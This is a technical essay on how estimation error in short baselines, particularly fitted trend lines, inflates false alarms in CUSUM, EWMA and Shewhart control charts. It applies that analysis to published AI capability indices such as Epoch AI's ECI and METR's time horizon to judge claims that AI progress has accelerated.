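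On a given baseline, a chart with an ARL above 200 counted as better than one with an ARL below 200. If both ARLs were on the same side of 200, the closer one counted as better. Differences of less than 10 were ties. With 50 single observations, the CUSUM did worse than the EWMA on 45.3% of baselines, mostly because its ARL was further above the target. With 50 subgroups of five, it did worse on 23.7%. The Shewhart chart tended to do worse than both of the others with single observations and better than both with subgroups of five, so the ranking of the charts depends on the baseline.

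### A simulation for short runs

An average run length (ARL) of 200 is of little use to someone who expects to collect only 30 more points. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, studies a CUSUM for production runs of 30 inspections, where the charted value is the ratio of two measurements. Performance is measured by a truncated ARL, which counts a run without an alarm as 31 and has a target of 30. Tran simulated 200 baselines for each of several sizes, designed a chart from each baseline and calculated the chart's true truncated ARL.

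With 25 subgroups of five, the average was 29.16, and one baseline in twenty gave 24.93 or less. With 100 subgroups, the average rose to 29.71, within about 1% of the target. Tran therefore recommends at least 100 subgroups for anyone who needs a firm guarantee, the same number Quesenberry gives for subgroups of five.

The cap at 31 compresses the scale, so a 1% error matters more than it appears to. If the false-alarm rate is roughly constant, a truncated ARL of 30 corresponds to a 6% chance of a false alarm during the run, while 24.93 corresponds to about 36%. Even with 100 subgroups, the worst 5% of baselines had truncated ARLs of 27.57 or less, which corresponds to a false-alarm chance of at least 21%. Tran's design also treats the in-control ratio as known and estimates only the variability and correlation of the two measurements. The results therefore exclude errors in the baseline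 level, the kind a CUSUM accumulates most readily.

### Thirteen points

Most of these studies start at 25 to 50 baseline points, many of which are averages of five measurements. The ECI line is based on 13 single scores. Running a benchmark five times on the same model would not produce the kind of subgroup these studies assume, because the repeats would reduce measurement noise but not the differences between models.

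Under the formulas for a level baseline, a two-sided Shewhart chart with a target ARL of 200 would have an ARL below 50 for about 23% of 13-point baselines, compared with about 5% of 50-point baselines. This assumes that the standard deviation is estimated in the ordinary way and that the estimated mean is exactly right. If only the mean is uncertain, an error of one standard error in either direction reduces the ARL of a two-sided CUSUM with a 13-point baseline from 200 to about 73. About a third of baselines have an error at least that large.

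At seven record-setting models a year, collecting 50 baseline points would take seven years, Quesenberry's 300 would take more than forty, and the 2,800 needed for a consistent EWMA would take four centuries. The trend would also have to stay the same throughout, and the current one began only in September 2024.

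## What changes when the baseline is a sloping line fitted to a few points?

When the baseline is level, an error in the estimated mean adds the same amount to every later deviation. A fitted line can also have the wrong slope, and the effect of that error grows with every new point, even though the underlying trend hasn't changed. How quickly this leads to false alarms depends on how many baseline points there are and how long a period they cover.

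### The error of a fitted line

Suppose that the process in control follows $y_t = a + b\,t + e_t$, where the noise terms $e_t$ are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$. The analyst has $m$ baseline points at times $t_1, \dots, t_m$, with mean time $\bar t$ and mean value $\bar y$. A least-squares line always passes through the point $(\bar t, \bar y)$, so its prediction for time $t$ is

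$$\hat y_t = \bar y + \hat b\,(t - \bar t), \qquad \hat b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)\,y_i}{S_{xx}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum (t_i - \bar t)^2.$$

$S_{xx}$ measures how widely the baseline times spread around their mean.

The prediction contains two errors. The mean $\bar y$ averages $m$ independent noise terms, so its variance is $\sigma^2/m$. The estimated slope $\hat b$ gives each noise term the weight $(t_i - \bar t)/S_{xx}$. The squares of these weights add up to $1/S_{xx}$, so the variance of the slope is $\sigma^2/S_{xx}$. The two errors are uncorrelated, because the differences $t_i - \bar t$ add up to zero. The new point also brings noise of its own, with variance $\sigma^2$. Adding the three parts gives the variance of the gap between a new point and the fitted line:

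$$\text{Var}(y_t - \hat y_t) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{S_{xx}}\right).$$

The 1 is the new point's own noise, which more baseline data can't reduce. The $1/m$ comes from the error in the level and is the same at every date. The last term comes from the error in the slope. It is zero at $\bar t$, the middle of the baseline period, and grows with the square of the distance from there. A wrong slope tilts the line about its midpoint, so when monitoring starts, the line is already off by the slope error times half the length of the baseline period.

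If the points are one time unit apart, then $S_{xx} = m(m^2-1)/12$. Doubling the length of such a baseline therefore divides the variance of the slope by about eight, while the variance of the level only halves. Adding points within the same period helps much less. Eight points have $S_{xx} = 42$. Sixteen points have $S_{xx} = 340$ if they cover twice the time, but only 74 if they are squeezed into the original period.

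Economists know this result from forecasting. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the forecast variance stays bounded if the trend is known but grows with the square of the forecast horizon once the trend is an estimate. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, wrote the variance for a forecast $h$ steps after the last of $m$ baseline points as approximately

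$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{m} + \frac{12h}{m^2} + \frac{12h^2}{m^3}\right).$$

The result is slightly too large for a short baseline because it treats $m+1$ as equal to $m$. The growth with $h^2$ also assumes a baseline of fixed length. If the analyst keeps adding new points to the baseline, the variance grows more slowly or not at all.

### Eight baseline points

Take eight baseline points at times 1 to 8, so that $\bar t = 4.5$ and $S_{xx} = 42$. At point 9, the first new one, the standard error of the line is

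$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{4.5^2}{42}} = 0.78\,\sigma.$$

At point 16, which is 11.5 points from the middle of the baseline, the fitted line has a standard error of $1.81\,\sigma$, so its error is typically larger than the noise in the data. A level baseline of eight points would have a standard error of $0.35\,\sigma$ at both dates.

The analyst must also estimate $\sigma$, usually by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $m-2$ and taking the square root to get $s$. The divisor is $m-2$ because fitting a level and a slope uses up two of the $m$ degrees of freedom, which leaves six here. With so few, $s$ is at least 39% too low one time in ten. When that happens, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the line are only 1.8 true standard deviations away or less, and 7% of points or more would give false alarms even if the fitted line were exactly right.

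The two problems combine in a simple way if the noise is normal. The ratio

$$T = \frac{y_t - \hat y_t}{s\,\sqrt{1 + 1/m + (t-\bar t)^2/S_{xx}}}$$

follows Student's $t$ distribution with $m-2$ degrees of freedom. A plug-in chart ignores the square root and raises an alarm when $y_t$ is more than $3s$ from the line. This is the same as an alarm when $T$ is beyond 3 divided by the square root. At point 9 the square root is 1.27, so the real limit for $T$ is 2.37. A $t$ variable with six degrees of freedom is beyond that, in one direction or the other, 5.6% of the time. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

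| Point | Standard error of the line | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a false alarm at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.78 σ | 1.27 σ | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.92 σ | 1.36 σ | 6.9% |
| 12 | 1.21 σ | 1.57 σ | 10.5% |
| 14 | 1.51 σ | 1.81 σ | 14.8% |
| 16 | 1.81 σ | 2.07 σ | 20% |

The chart is designed to have a false alarm rate of 0.27% per point, but the true rate is about 20 times that at the first new point and more than 70 times that at the eighth. Over the eight new points, the chart produces 0.96 false alarms on average instead of 0.02. A user with a badly tilted baseline can get several in a row, while many other users get none.

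At point 9, uncertainty about the noise $\sigma$ causes more false alarms than uncertainty about the line. The false-alarm rate would be 2.4% if only $\sigma$ were uncertain and 1.8% if only the line were. At point 16, uncertainty about $\sigma$ alone would still give 2.4%, but uncertainty about the line alone would give 15%. A better estimate of the noise, perhaps from similar series, would therefore help at first but wouldn't keep the chart reliable for long.

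Longer baselines help a great deal, though even 50 points don't bring the rate down to the design value:

| Baseline points | Standard error of the line at the first new point | False-alarm chance at the first new point | At the eighth new point | When monitoring has lasted as long as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 σ | 5.6% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.46 σ | 1.4% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 σ | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

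For long baselines, the variance of the fitted line is close to $4\sigma^2/m$ at the first new point and $28\sigma^2/m$ at the point in the last column. The variance of a level baseline is $\sigma^2/m$ at both points. A sloping baseline therefore needs about four times as many points as a level one to predict the first new value equally well, and about 28 times as many to predict a value equally well once monitoring has lasted as long as the baseline.

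All these rates assume normal noise. Heavier tails would raise them further, and would do so even if the analyst knew the line exactly.

### The slope error in a CUSUM

A CUSUM adds up deviations, so it also adds up the growing error in the line. Suppose the noise estimate is right and the estimated slope is one standard error too low. With eight baseline points, this error is $\sigma/\sqrt{42}$, or $0.154\,\sigma$ per point. It raises the standardised residual at time $t$ by $0.154\,(t - 4.5)$, which is 0.69 at point 9 and 1.77 at point 16.

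The usual allowance of $k = 0.5$ is too small to offset this error. At point 9 the sum already tends to rise by 0.19 instead of falling by 0.5, and it rises faster with each later point. For equally spaced data, a slope error of one standard error exceeds the allowance at the first new point whenever the baseline has 13 points or fewer.

In general, a slope that is too low by $d$ standard deviations per point adds

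$$d\,\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{m-1}{2} + j\right) = \frac{d\,n\,(n+m)}{2}$$

to the sum of the first $n$ residuals. Once $n$ is large compared with $m$, this grows with the square of time and so outpaces both a level error and the noise. With eight baseline points and eight new ones, a slope error of one standard error contributes 9.9. A level error of one standard error contributes 2.8, which is also the standard deviation of the accumulated noise.

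After eight new points, the slope error alone brings the sum to 5.9, with an allowance of 0.5 already subtracted for each point. A CUSUM with $h = 5$ would thus raise a false alarm by the eighth point even if the new points had no noise. The table gives the same calculation for longer baselines.

| Baseline points | Slope error of one standard error, per point | First new point at which the error exceeds $k = 0.5$ | New point at which it carries the sum past $h = 5$ by itself |
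|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.154 σ | 1st | 8th |
| 20 | 0.039 σ | 4th | 19th |
| 50 | 0.010 σ | 27th | 58th |

The estimated slope is at least one standard error too low for about 16% of baselines and at least one standard error too high for another 16%, so errors this large are not unusual. Random noise will often trigger the alarm sooner.

If the user restarts the chart after a false alarm, the next false alarm tends to come even sooner, because the fitted line has moved further from the true trend. In the eight-point example without noise, the first alarm comes at the eighth new point and the second only four points later. Gandy and Kvaløy observe that users usually keep running a chart for some time without re-estimating the baseline, even after an alarm.

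An estimated slope that is too high has the opposite effect and can hide a real acceleration. Suppose the estimate is one standard error too high, and the true slope rises by that amount after point 8. The true line then runs parallel to the fitted one, $0.54\,\sigma$ below it. The residuals therefore stay slightly negative on average, and a chart for increases has no upward shift to detect, however long it runs.

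This also undermines the average run length (ARL) as a measure. If the estimated slope is too high, the residuals sink and a chart with only an upper limit becomes less and less likely to raise an alarm. While the process is in control, the chart has a positive probability of never raising one, so its conditional ARL for that baseline is infinite. Half of all baselines have slopes that are too high, so the average over baselines is infinite too, even though users with the other half get more and more false alarms. A chart with two limits will eventually give a false alarm, but its run length no longer follows a geometric distribution, even for a single baseline, because the false-alarm rate keeps changing. The chance of a false alarm within a stated number of points remains meaningful for both kinds of chart.

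### Noise that does not return to the line

The calculations so far assume that each point's noise is independent, so a high score doesn't affect the next one. Technologies often behave differently, because an unusually large advance may permanently raise the level from which later advances start. The simplest model of this is a random walk with drift, in which each value equals the previous one plus a fixed step and some new noise. The noise accumulates, so the series can move far from any straight line even though the average step stays the same.

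Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted this model to the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels. They took the logarithm of each cost, estimated the average yearly change from the last $m$ changes, and forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead. If the yearly changes are independent, the variance of the forecast error, in units of the variance of one yearly change, is

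$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term is the accumulated noise. The second is the error in the estimated trend, which again grows with the square of time and exceeds the noise in forecasts more than $m$ years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what followed. Most of the tests used a baseline of only five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. However, the mean squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if yearly changes were independent, and the model matched them only after Farmer and Lafond allowed neighbouring changes to be positively correlated. Longer baselines, of up to 16 changes, reduced the errors roughly as expected. The growing slope error is therefore visible in real technology data, although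 the data are costs, not measures of AI capability.

An analyst who fits a straight line to a random walk will also be far too confident about the slope. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods with an average growth of 2.5% per period. The standard formula gave the fitted slope a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the slopes varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 0.51, twelve times as much. The false-alarm rates in the eight-point example are therefore probably too low for a series whose noise accumulates. An analyst would have trouble telling whether it does, since Farmer and Lafond consider most of their own series, often 15 or 20 points long, much too short for the usual tests.

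If the noise accumulates, it makes more sense to chart the change from one point to the next than the distance from a line. The slope then becomes the mean of a level series, and an error in it adds a constant amount to each charted value. But if the noise is independent, charting changes makes a new slope much harder to detect. Each change contains the noise of two points, which doubles its variance, and the new slope appears only as a small constant shift instead of a widening gap.

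### What studies of linear profiles found

Most research on control charts for fitted lines deals with "profiles". A linear profile is a straight-line relationship between two variables that the user measures again in every sample. In one semiconductor application, each sample consists of pressure measurements at several rates of gas flow, and the chart shows whether the intercept, the slope or the scatter around the line has changed.

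In 2012, Mahmoud was the first to compare charts that monitor a sloping line against an estimated baseline. Estimating the baseline from a small number of profiles severely affected all three methods he studied, both in control and after a change. In 2015, Aly, Mahmoud and Woodall compared how much performance varied between users, measured by the standard deviation of the conditional average run length. A method that combines three EWMA charts, for the intercept, slope and scatter, generally varied least.

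Ahmadi Yazdi, Zeinal Hamadani and Amiri (2019), in *Phase II monitoring of multivariate simple linear profiles with estimated parameters*, reviewed both studies and added simulations of profiles with two outcomes, each following its own line. They treated the noise as known and estimated only the lines. The target ARL was 200. With ten baseline profiles and a smoothing weight of 0.2, their three methods had average ARLs of 44, 58 and 85. With 200 profiles, the averages were between 167 and 181. Smaller smoothing weights made the results for ten profiles worse, as they do with a level baseline.

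*Effect of Estimation on Simple Linear Profile Monitoring under Non-normality* (Aytaçoğlu and Türker Bayrak, 2019) reports average run lengths between 250 and 757 with ten baseline profiles, the same target and normal noise. This only seems to contradict the finding above, because the simulations also estimated the noise and, as with a level baseline, a few extremely long runs dominate the averages. The standard deviations of the run lengths were between about 3,800 and 27,600. The assumption of normal noise also matters. In the same simulations, when the noise had very heavy tails (a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom), the average run length of one method fell from 198 to 39 even with a perfectly known baseline.

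In *Effect of phase I estimation error on the monitoring of simple linear profiles*, Noorossana, Aminmadani and Saghaei (2015) report that, for the method with three EWMA charts, estimating the baseline from 100 profiles of four points each raises the false-alarm rate in the first twenty samples by 97%. The increase falls to 29% with 300 profiles and 2.4% with 900. The 97% figure may be too high, because Aytaçoğlu and Türker Bayrak's run lengths for a nearly identical chart with 120 profiles imply, by a rough calculation, an increase of about a third. Either way, a baseline estimated from several hundred measurements produces noticeably more early false alarms than the design allows.

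These results understate the problem for a trend over time. In all three sets of simulations, every sample measures the outcome at the same four values of the explanatory variable (2, 4, 6 and 8), so the chart never extends the line beyond the baseline data. With ten baseline profiles, the standard error of the fitted line is $0.16\,\sigma$ in the middle and $0.26\,\sigma$ at the ends, and these values stay the same for every later sample. An error in the slope therefore shifts the chart by a constant amount, as an error in a level baseline does.

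On a trend chart, by contrast, the explanatory variable is time, so every new point falls outside the range used to fit the line, and each is farther out than the last. If the explanatory variable in these studies moved on to 20, the standard error of the fitted line with ten profiles would be $1.07\,\sigma$. With 500 profiles, it would be only $0.04\,\sigma$ at the edge of the old range but $0.95\,\sigma$ at 100. A sample size that is large enough for a profile chart can therefore be too small for a trend chart if the user keeps the same line for long enough.

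Each profile also provides more information than one new point in a trend. Its four measurements are enough to estimate a new slope and compare it with the old one. They also leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, so ten profiles provide twenty, compared with six for the eight-point line. A new point in a trend gives only its distance from the line, and the analyst cannot tell from that distance alone whether the slope has changed, the baseline slope was wrong, or the point has unusually large noise.

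## How firmly do published measures of AI progress fix a baseline?

Claims that AI progress has sped up rest largely on the ECI and the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both series cover only a short period before the suspected change, and the ECI's early scores are also its least certain.

The statistical model behind the ECI gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each benchmark a difficulty $b$ and a steepness $a$. It predicts that the AI model will score $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$ on the benchmark, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The unit of ability is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

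METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

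### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a new ECI record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with a fitted pace of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it.

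Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both measure how badly a curve fits and add a penalty for every parameter, so lower values are better.

| Fit | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines with a break | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break, and the BIC difference to a Bayes factor of 5.7. Both figures probably overstate the evidence for the break. The AIC tends to favour complicated models when data are scarce, and the standard small-sample correction reduces the evidence ratio to about 2. Both criteria also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching over thousands of dates gives the model more freedom to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would.

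Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new data sets from the 17 points, with replacement. The two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The same kind of resampling gave these 90% intervals:

| Quantity | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 6 to 11 points a year |
| Pace after the break | 13 to 18 points a year |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | March 2023 to August 2024 |

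The two ranges for the pace don't overlap, which supports an acceleration. The date of the break is much less certain. Its range spans 17 months, and the earlier trend contains five to nine records depending on where in that range the break falls.

### The six records before the break

With the break at 8 April 2024, the earlier trend has six records. The intervals in the table are Epoch AI's own.

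| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |

The first four came out within 14 weeks. Together they help estimate a slope little more than a single point would, so the baseline effectively depends on three dates.

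A least-squares line through the six scores rises by 9.0 points a year, and the scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The slope has a standard error of 2.6 points a year and, with only four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval from 1.9 to 16.2. That interval includes the later pace of 15.5 points a year.

Claude 3 Opus accounts for much of the result. Without it, a line fitted to the other five records has a slope of 14.6 points a year, close to the later pace. An observer who had fitted a line at the end of 2023 would have expected Claude 3 Opus to score about 141, and might have concluded from its actual score that progress had slowed sharply.

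Epoch AI's interval of 6 to 11 points a year is much narrower, partly because it uses data from after the break. The two fitted lines must meet at the break, so the later records help constrain the earlier line. Someone monitoring the trend in April 2024 would have had neither those records nor any reason to end the baseline on that date.

### A CUSUM on the next eleven records

Suppose an observer nevertheless took the six-point line as the baseline and charted the next 11 records with a plug-in CUSUM. The table uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2.84$, which give an in-control ARL of about 100 when the baseline is known. The last column gives the standard error of prediction, which covers both the uncertainty in the fitted line and the scatter around it.

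| Record | Release | ECI | Distance from the line | Standardised | CUSUM | Prediction standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.3 | −3.6 | −0.69 | 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | −3.4 | −0.65 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | +0.3 | 0.06 | 0 | 7.3 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.4 | +1.7 | 0.33 | 0 | 7.8 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | +5.2 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
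| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apr 2025 | 144.0 | +4.1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 8.9 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 146.8 | +6.7 | 1.28 | 1.57 | 9.0 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 148.8 | +7.3 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | +7.1 | 1.37 | 3.35 (alarm) | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | +6.0 | 1.14 | 3.99 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 154.0 | +8.6 | 1.65 | 5.14 | 10.2 |

The alarm sounds at GPT-5, the ninth new record, 16 months after the estimated break. Yet all 11 records are less than one prediction standard error from the line. If the old trend had continued, the chance of a score at least as far above the line as Gemini 3 Pro's would have been about 22%.

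The CUSUM raises an alarm because it counts five moderately high values in a row as separate pieces of evidence, but a single error in the slope would also produce them. If the true pace had always been 11.6 points a year, one standard error above the fitted 9.0, and nothing had changed in April 2024, the slope error would push the sum past 2.84 at the sixth new record, even with no noise in the new scores. That is earlier than the actual alarm. Any slope at least 0.61 standard errors too low would push the sum past 2.84 by the eleventh record, and about 27% of baselines would have such a slope. The design allows only about a 10% chance of a false alarm over 11 points, from all causes combined.

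The noise estimate is no more certain. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 15 points. If the true value were 3 points, the standardised values in the table would be about 70% larger.

Waiting for more records doesn't solve the problem if the observer keeps the six-point baseline and tests one score at a time, because the prediction error grows along with the gap between the new records and the old line. If records keep rising at 14 to 15.5 points a year, the ratio of the gap to its standard error approaches a value between 2.0 and 2.5. The ratio must exceed 2.78 for a score to fall outside a 95% interval with four degrees of freedom. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is almost 20 points, or only 1.6 prediction standard errors, above the extended line.

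### Other evidence for the acceleration

The acceleration may still be real. With a weak baseline, readers can't tell a real change from an error in the old trend, so evidence for a change has to come from other data.

METR's series has a much firmer early baseline than the ECI, although it too has only six records before October 2024, the month to which Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the time horizon. The records run from GPT-2 in 2019 to o1-preview in September 2024 and lie close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Their fitted slope has a 95% interval of about 13% in either direction, compared with 79% for the six ECI records. A 40% faster pace is well outside METR's interval. The spread of the dates and the scatter of the scores affect how firm a baseline is as much as the number of points does. One weakness of the METR baseline is that GPT-2's time horizon is only about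 two seconds and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted scores that were not used to fit them. The curves included a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and an exponential. The paper fitted each curve to a minimum of four or five points, predicted the later ones, then added one more point to the fit and predicted again. The comparison covered the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks.

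On the first three measures, progress had clearly accelerated relative to a single line. Across all three, the best predictor was two separate lines, with a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. The data therefore support faster progress more firmly than any particular date or shape for the change.

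On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little statistical power to detect a break.

The three measures that accelerated are not fully independent, because they all draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

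More recent ECI data strengthen the case considerably. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted one line to ten non-reasoning records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning records. Refitting the published scores gives slopes of 6.4 points a year for the non-reasoning models (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) and 14.2 for the reasoning models (12.8 to 15.6). Ordinary estimation error is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Dividing the models by type also avoids searching for the date that best splits the data, though Epoch AI chose the division after seeing the data.

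### Why records are unusual data

The intervals above treat the noise as independent and normal. A list of record scores fits neither assumption well.

Each record has to beat the previous one, so an unusually high score either forces the next record to be high as well or delays it until the trend has caught up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI's earlier data dates to 9 April 2025, was 4.1 points above the six-point line. The line rose by only 0.2 points in the week before o3 came out, so o3 had to be at least 3.9 points above it to count as a record. Including only records also cuts off the lower end of the distribution, because models that don't beat the current record never enter the series.

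The resulting tendency of neighbouring deviations to resemble each other is called positive autocorrelation. A CUSUM is especially vulnerable to it. If the correlation is $\phi$ between neighbours, $\phi^2$ between points two apart and so on, the variance of a long sum is larger than under independence by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

A correlation of 0.2 makes the variance 1.5 times as large. By a rough calculation, this reduces the in-control ARL of the CUSUM above from 100 to about a third of that, even if the baseline is known exactly.

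There are too few ECI data points to show how strong the correlation is. The five records after GPT-4 all fall below the non-reasoning line, and the last four all fall above it. That pattern could reflect correlated noise or a trend that was already bending upwards. Around the reasoning line, the estimated correlation between neighbouring points is 0.02, but with 13 points its standard error is nearly 0.3.

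Charting only records also makes a slowdown hard to detect, because if progress stopped, there would be no new records to plot. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared the data in three other ways. One used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Another carried the best score forward from day to day, and a third drew a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time. However, hundreds of daily values interpolated from 17 records contain no more information than the records themselves, and a chart that treated them as independent would give far more false alarms.

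### Errors and revisions in the scores

Each ECI score is an estimate, and the early ones are the least precise. Megatron-Turing NLG's interval is 33 points wide, compared with 7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI advises caution with all ECI estimates from before 2023, and four of the six baseline records date from then, but ordinary least squares gives every score the same weight. Most of the early intervals also extend much further below the central estimate than above it. If the first models' true abilities were lower than the central estimates, the old trend was steeper than 9 points a year and the acceleration was smaller.

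Scores can also change after publication. In the data up to December 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores only 127.2, and a version released in September 2024 scores 132.7. The correction moves the record by four months and makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-setter in between. A user of the ECI may have to redraw the baseline whenever Epoch AI revises the index, whereas a factory's recorded measurements normally stay fixed.

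METR's measure has become less precise at the top of its range. Cotra reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to guess how long a human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

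### The scores above the latest trend

The trend that Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded in November 2026 is based on 13 records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI had fitted the trend before the new scores arrived, so nobody chose the end of the baseline to make those scores look high.

A baseline of thirteen data points is still short, but it is much firmer than the one with six. The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the standard error of the slope is 0.6 points a year instead of 2.6. In early November, the prediction standard error was about 1.4 points, and Fable 5.2 was six points above the line, more than four times that. If the scores were exact and the noise independent and normal, the chance of a new record so far above the trend would be around one in a thousand.

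Epoch AI's published interval implies a chance of about one in twenty. The difference comes mostly from errors in the scores. Epoch AI refitted the line in 500 alternative versions of the index and combined the results with the scatter around each line. The resulting 90% interval is almost twice as wide as one calculated from the central scores alone. Its formula leaves out one source of error, because it uses the residual standard deviation without the extra factor (about 1.2 in November) for estimating a line from 13 points.

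Neighbouring models appear to share much of the error in their scores. The last four models in the baseline have 90% intervals five to six and a half points wide, yet their central scores are all within 1.6 points of the line. A shared error can tilt the line without adding scatter, so the residuals don't reveal it. But if Fable 5.2's score shares the error, its distance from the line is more certain than the published interval suggests. The right probability could therefore be anywhere between one in twenty and one in a thousand. Bogaart and colleagues add that Epoch AI changed its scoring method at about the time of the release, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

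GPT-6 Astra's earlier record of 169 was also above the trend line, which doesn't reach 169 until December 2026. Hong lists GPT-6.2 Astra beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which is further evidence that the high score was not peculiar to one model. But a chart that counts only strict records would leave out GPT-6.2 Astra if its score is no higher than Fable 5.2's, even though a second developer has reached nearly the same level.

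## Can the limits be adjusted to restore the intended false-alarm rate?

Wider control limits can bring the false-alarm rate back to its design value, even with a short baseline. How much wider they must be depends on what counts as restoring the rate, because the chart's actual rate varies with the baseline sample. The statisticians W. Albers and W. C. M. Kallenberg proposed two aims for the adjustment.

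The first is the bias criterion, which requires the chart to perform as designed on average over all possible baseline samples. The second is the exceedance criterion, which requires the user's own chart to do at least as well as the design with a stated probability, usually 90% or 95%. If CARL is the conditional ARL, $\text{ARL}_0$ the target and $p$ the accepted risk of a bad chart, the two are

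$$E[\text{CARL}] = \text{ARL}_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{CARL} \ge \text{ARL}_0) \ge 1-p.$$

The bias criterion can also apply to the false-alarm rate per point or to the chance of an alarm within a stated number of points.

*Estimation in Shewhart control charts* (Albers and Kallenberg, 2000) uses correction terms to reduce the recommended baseline for a Shewhart chart from at least 300 observations to 40. *Are estimated control charts in control?* (Albers and Kallenberg, 2001) derives corrections from the exceedance criterion. According to Does and colleagues, that criterion is much more useful, because a good average can still leave many users with a bad chart.

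### Why a correct average can mislead

On a three-sigma Shewhart chart with a level baseline of 50 subgroups of five, widening the limits from 3 to about 3.07 estimated standard deviations brings the average false-alarm rate to 0.27%. About 40% of users would still have a rate above 0.27%. Reducing that share to 10% requires limits of 3.24.

The correction also depends on which quantity is averaged. Correcting the average false-alarm rate widens the limits, but correcting the average ARL can narrow them, as in the earlier CUSUM example. In *Correction factors for Shewhart X and X̄ control charts to achieve desired unconditional ARL*, Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does (2016) calculated how far Shewhart limits must move to give the intended average ARL. For small samples the correction was negative, because a few very large ARLs raise the average. They count faster detection as a benefit of the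 corrected charts, but a negative correction also gives every user more false alarms.

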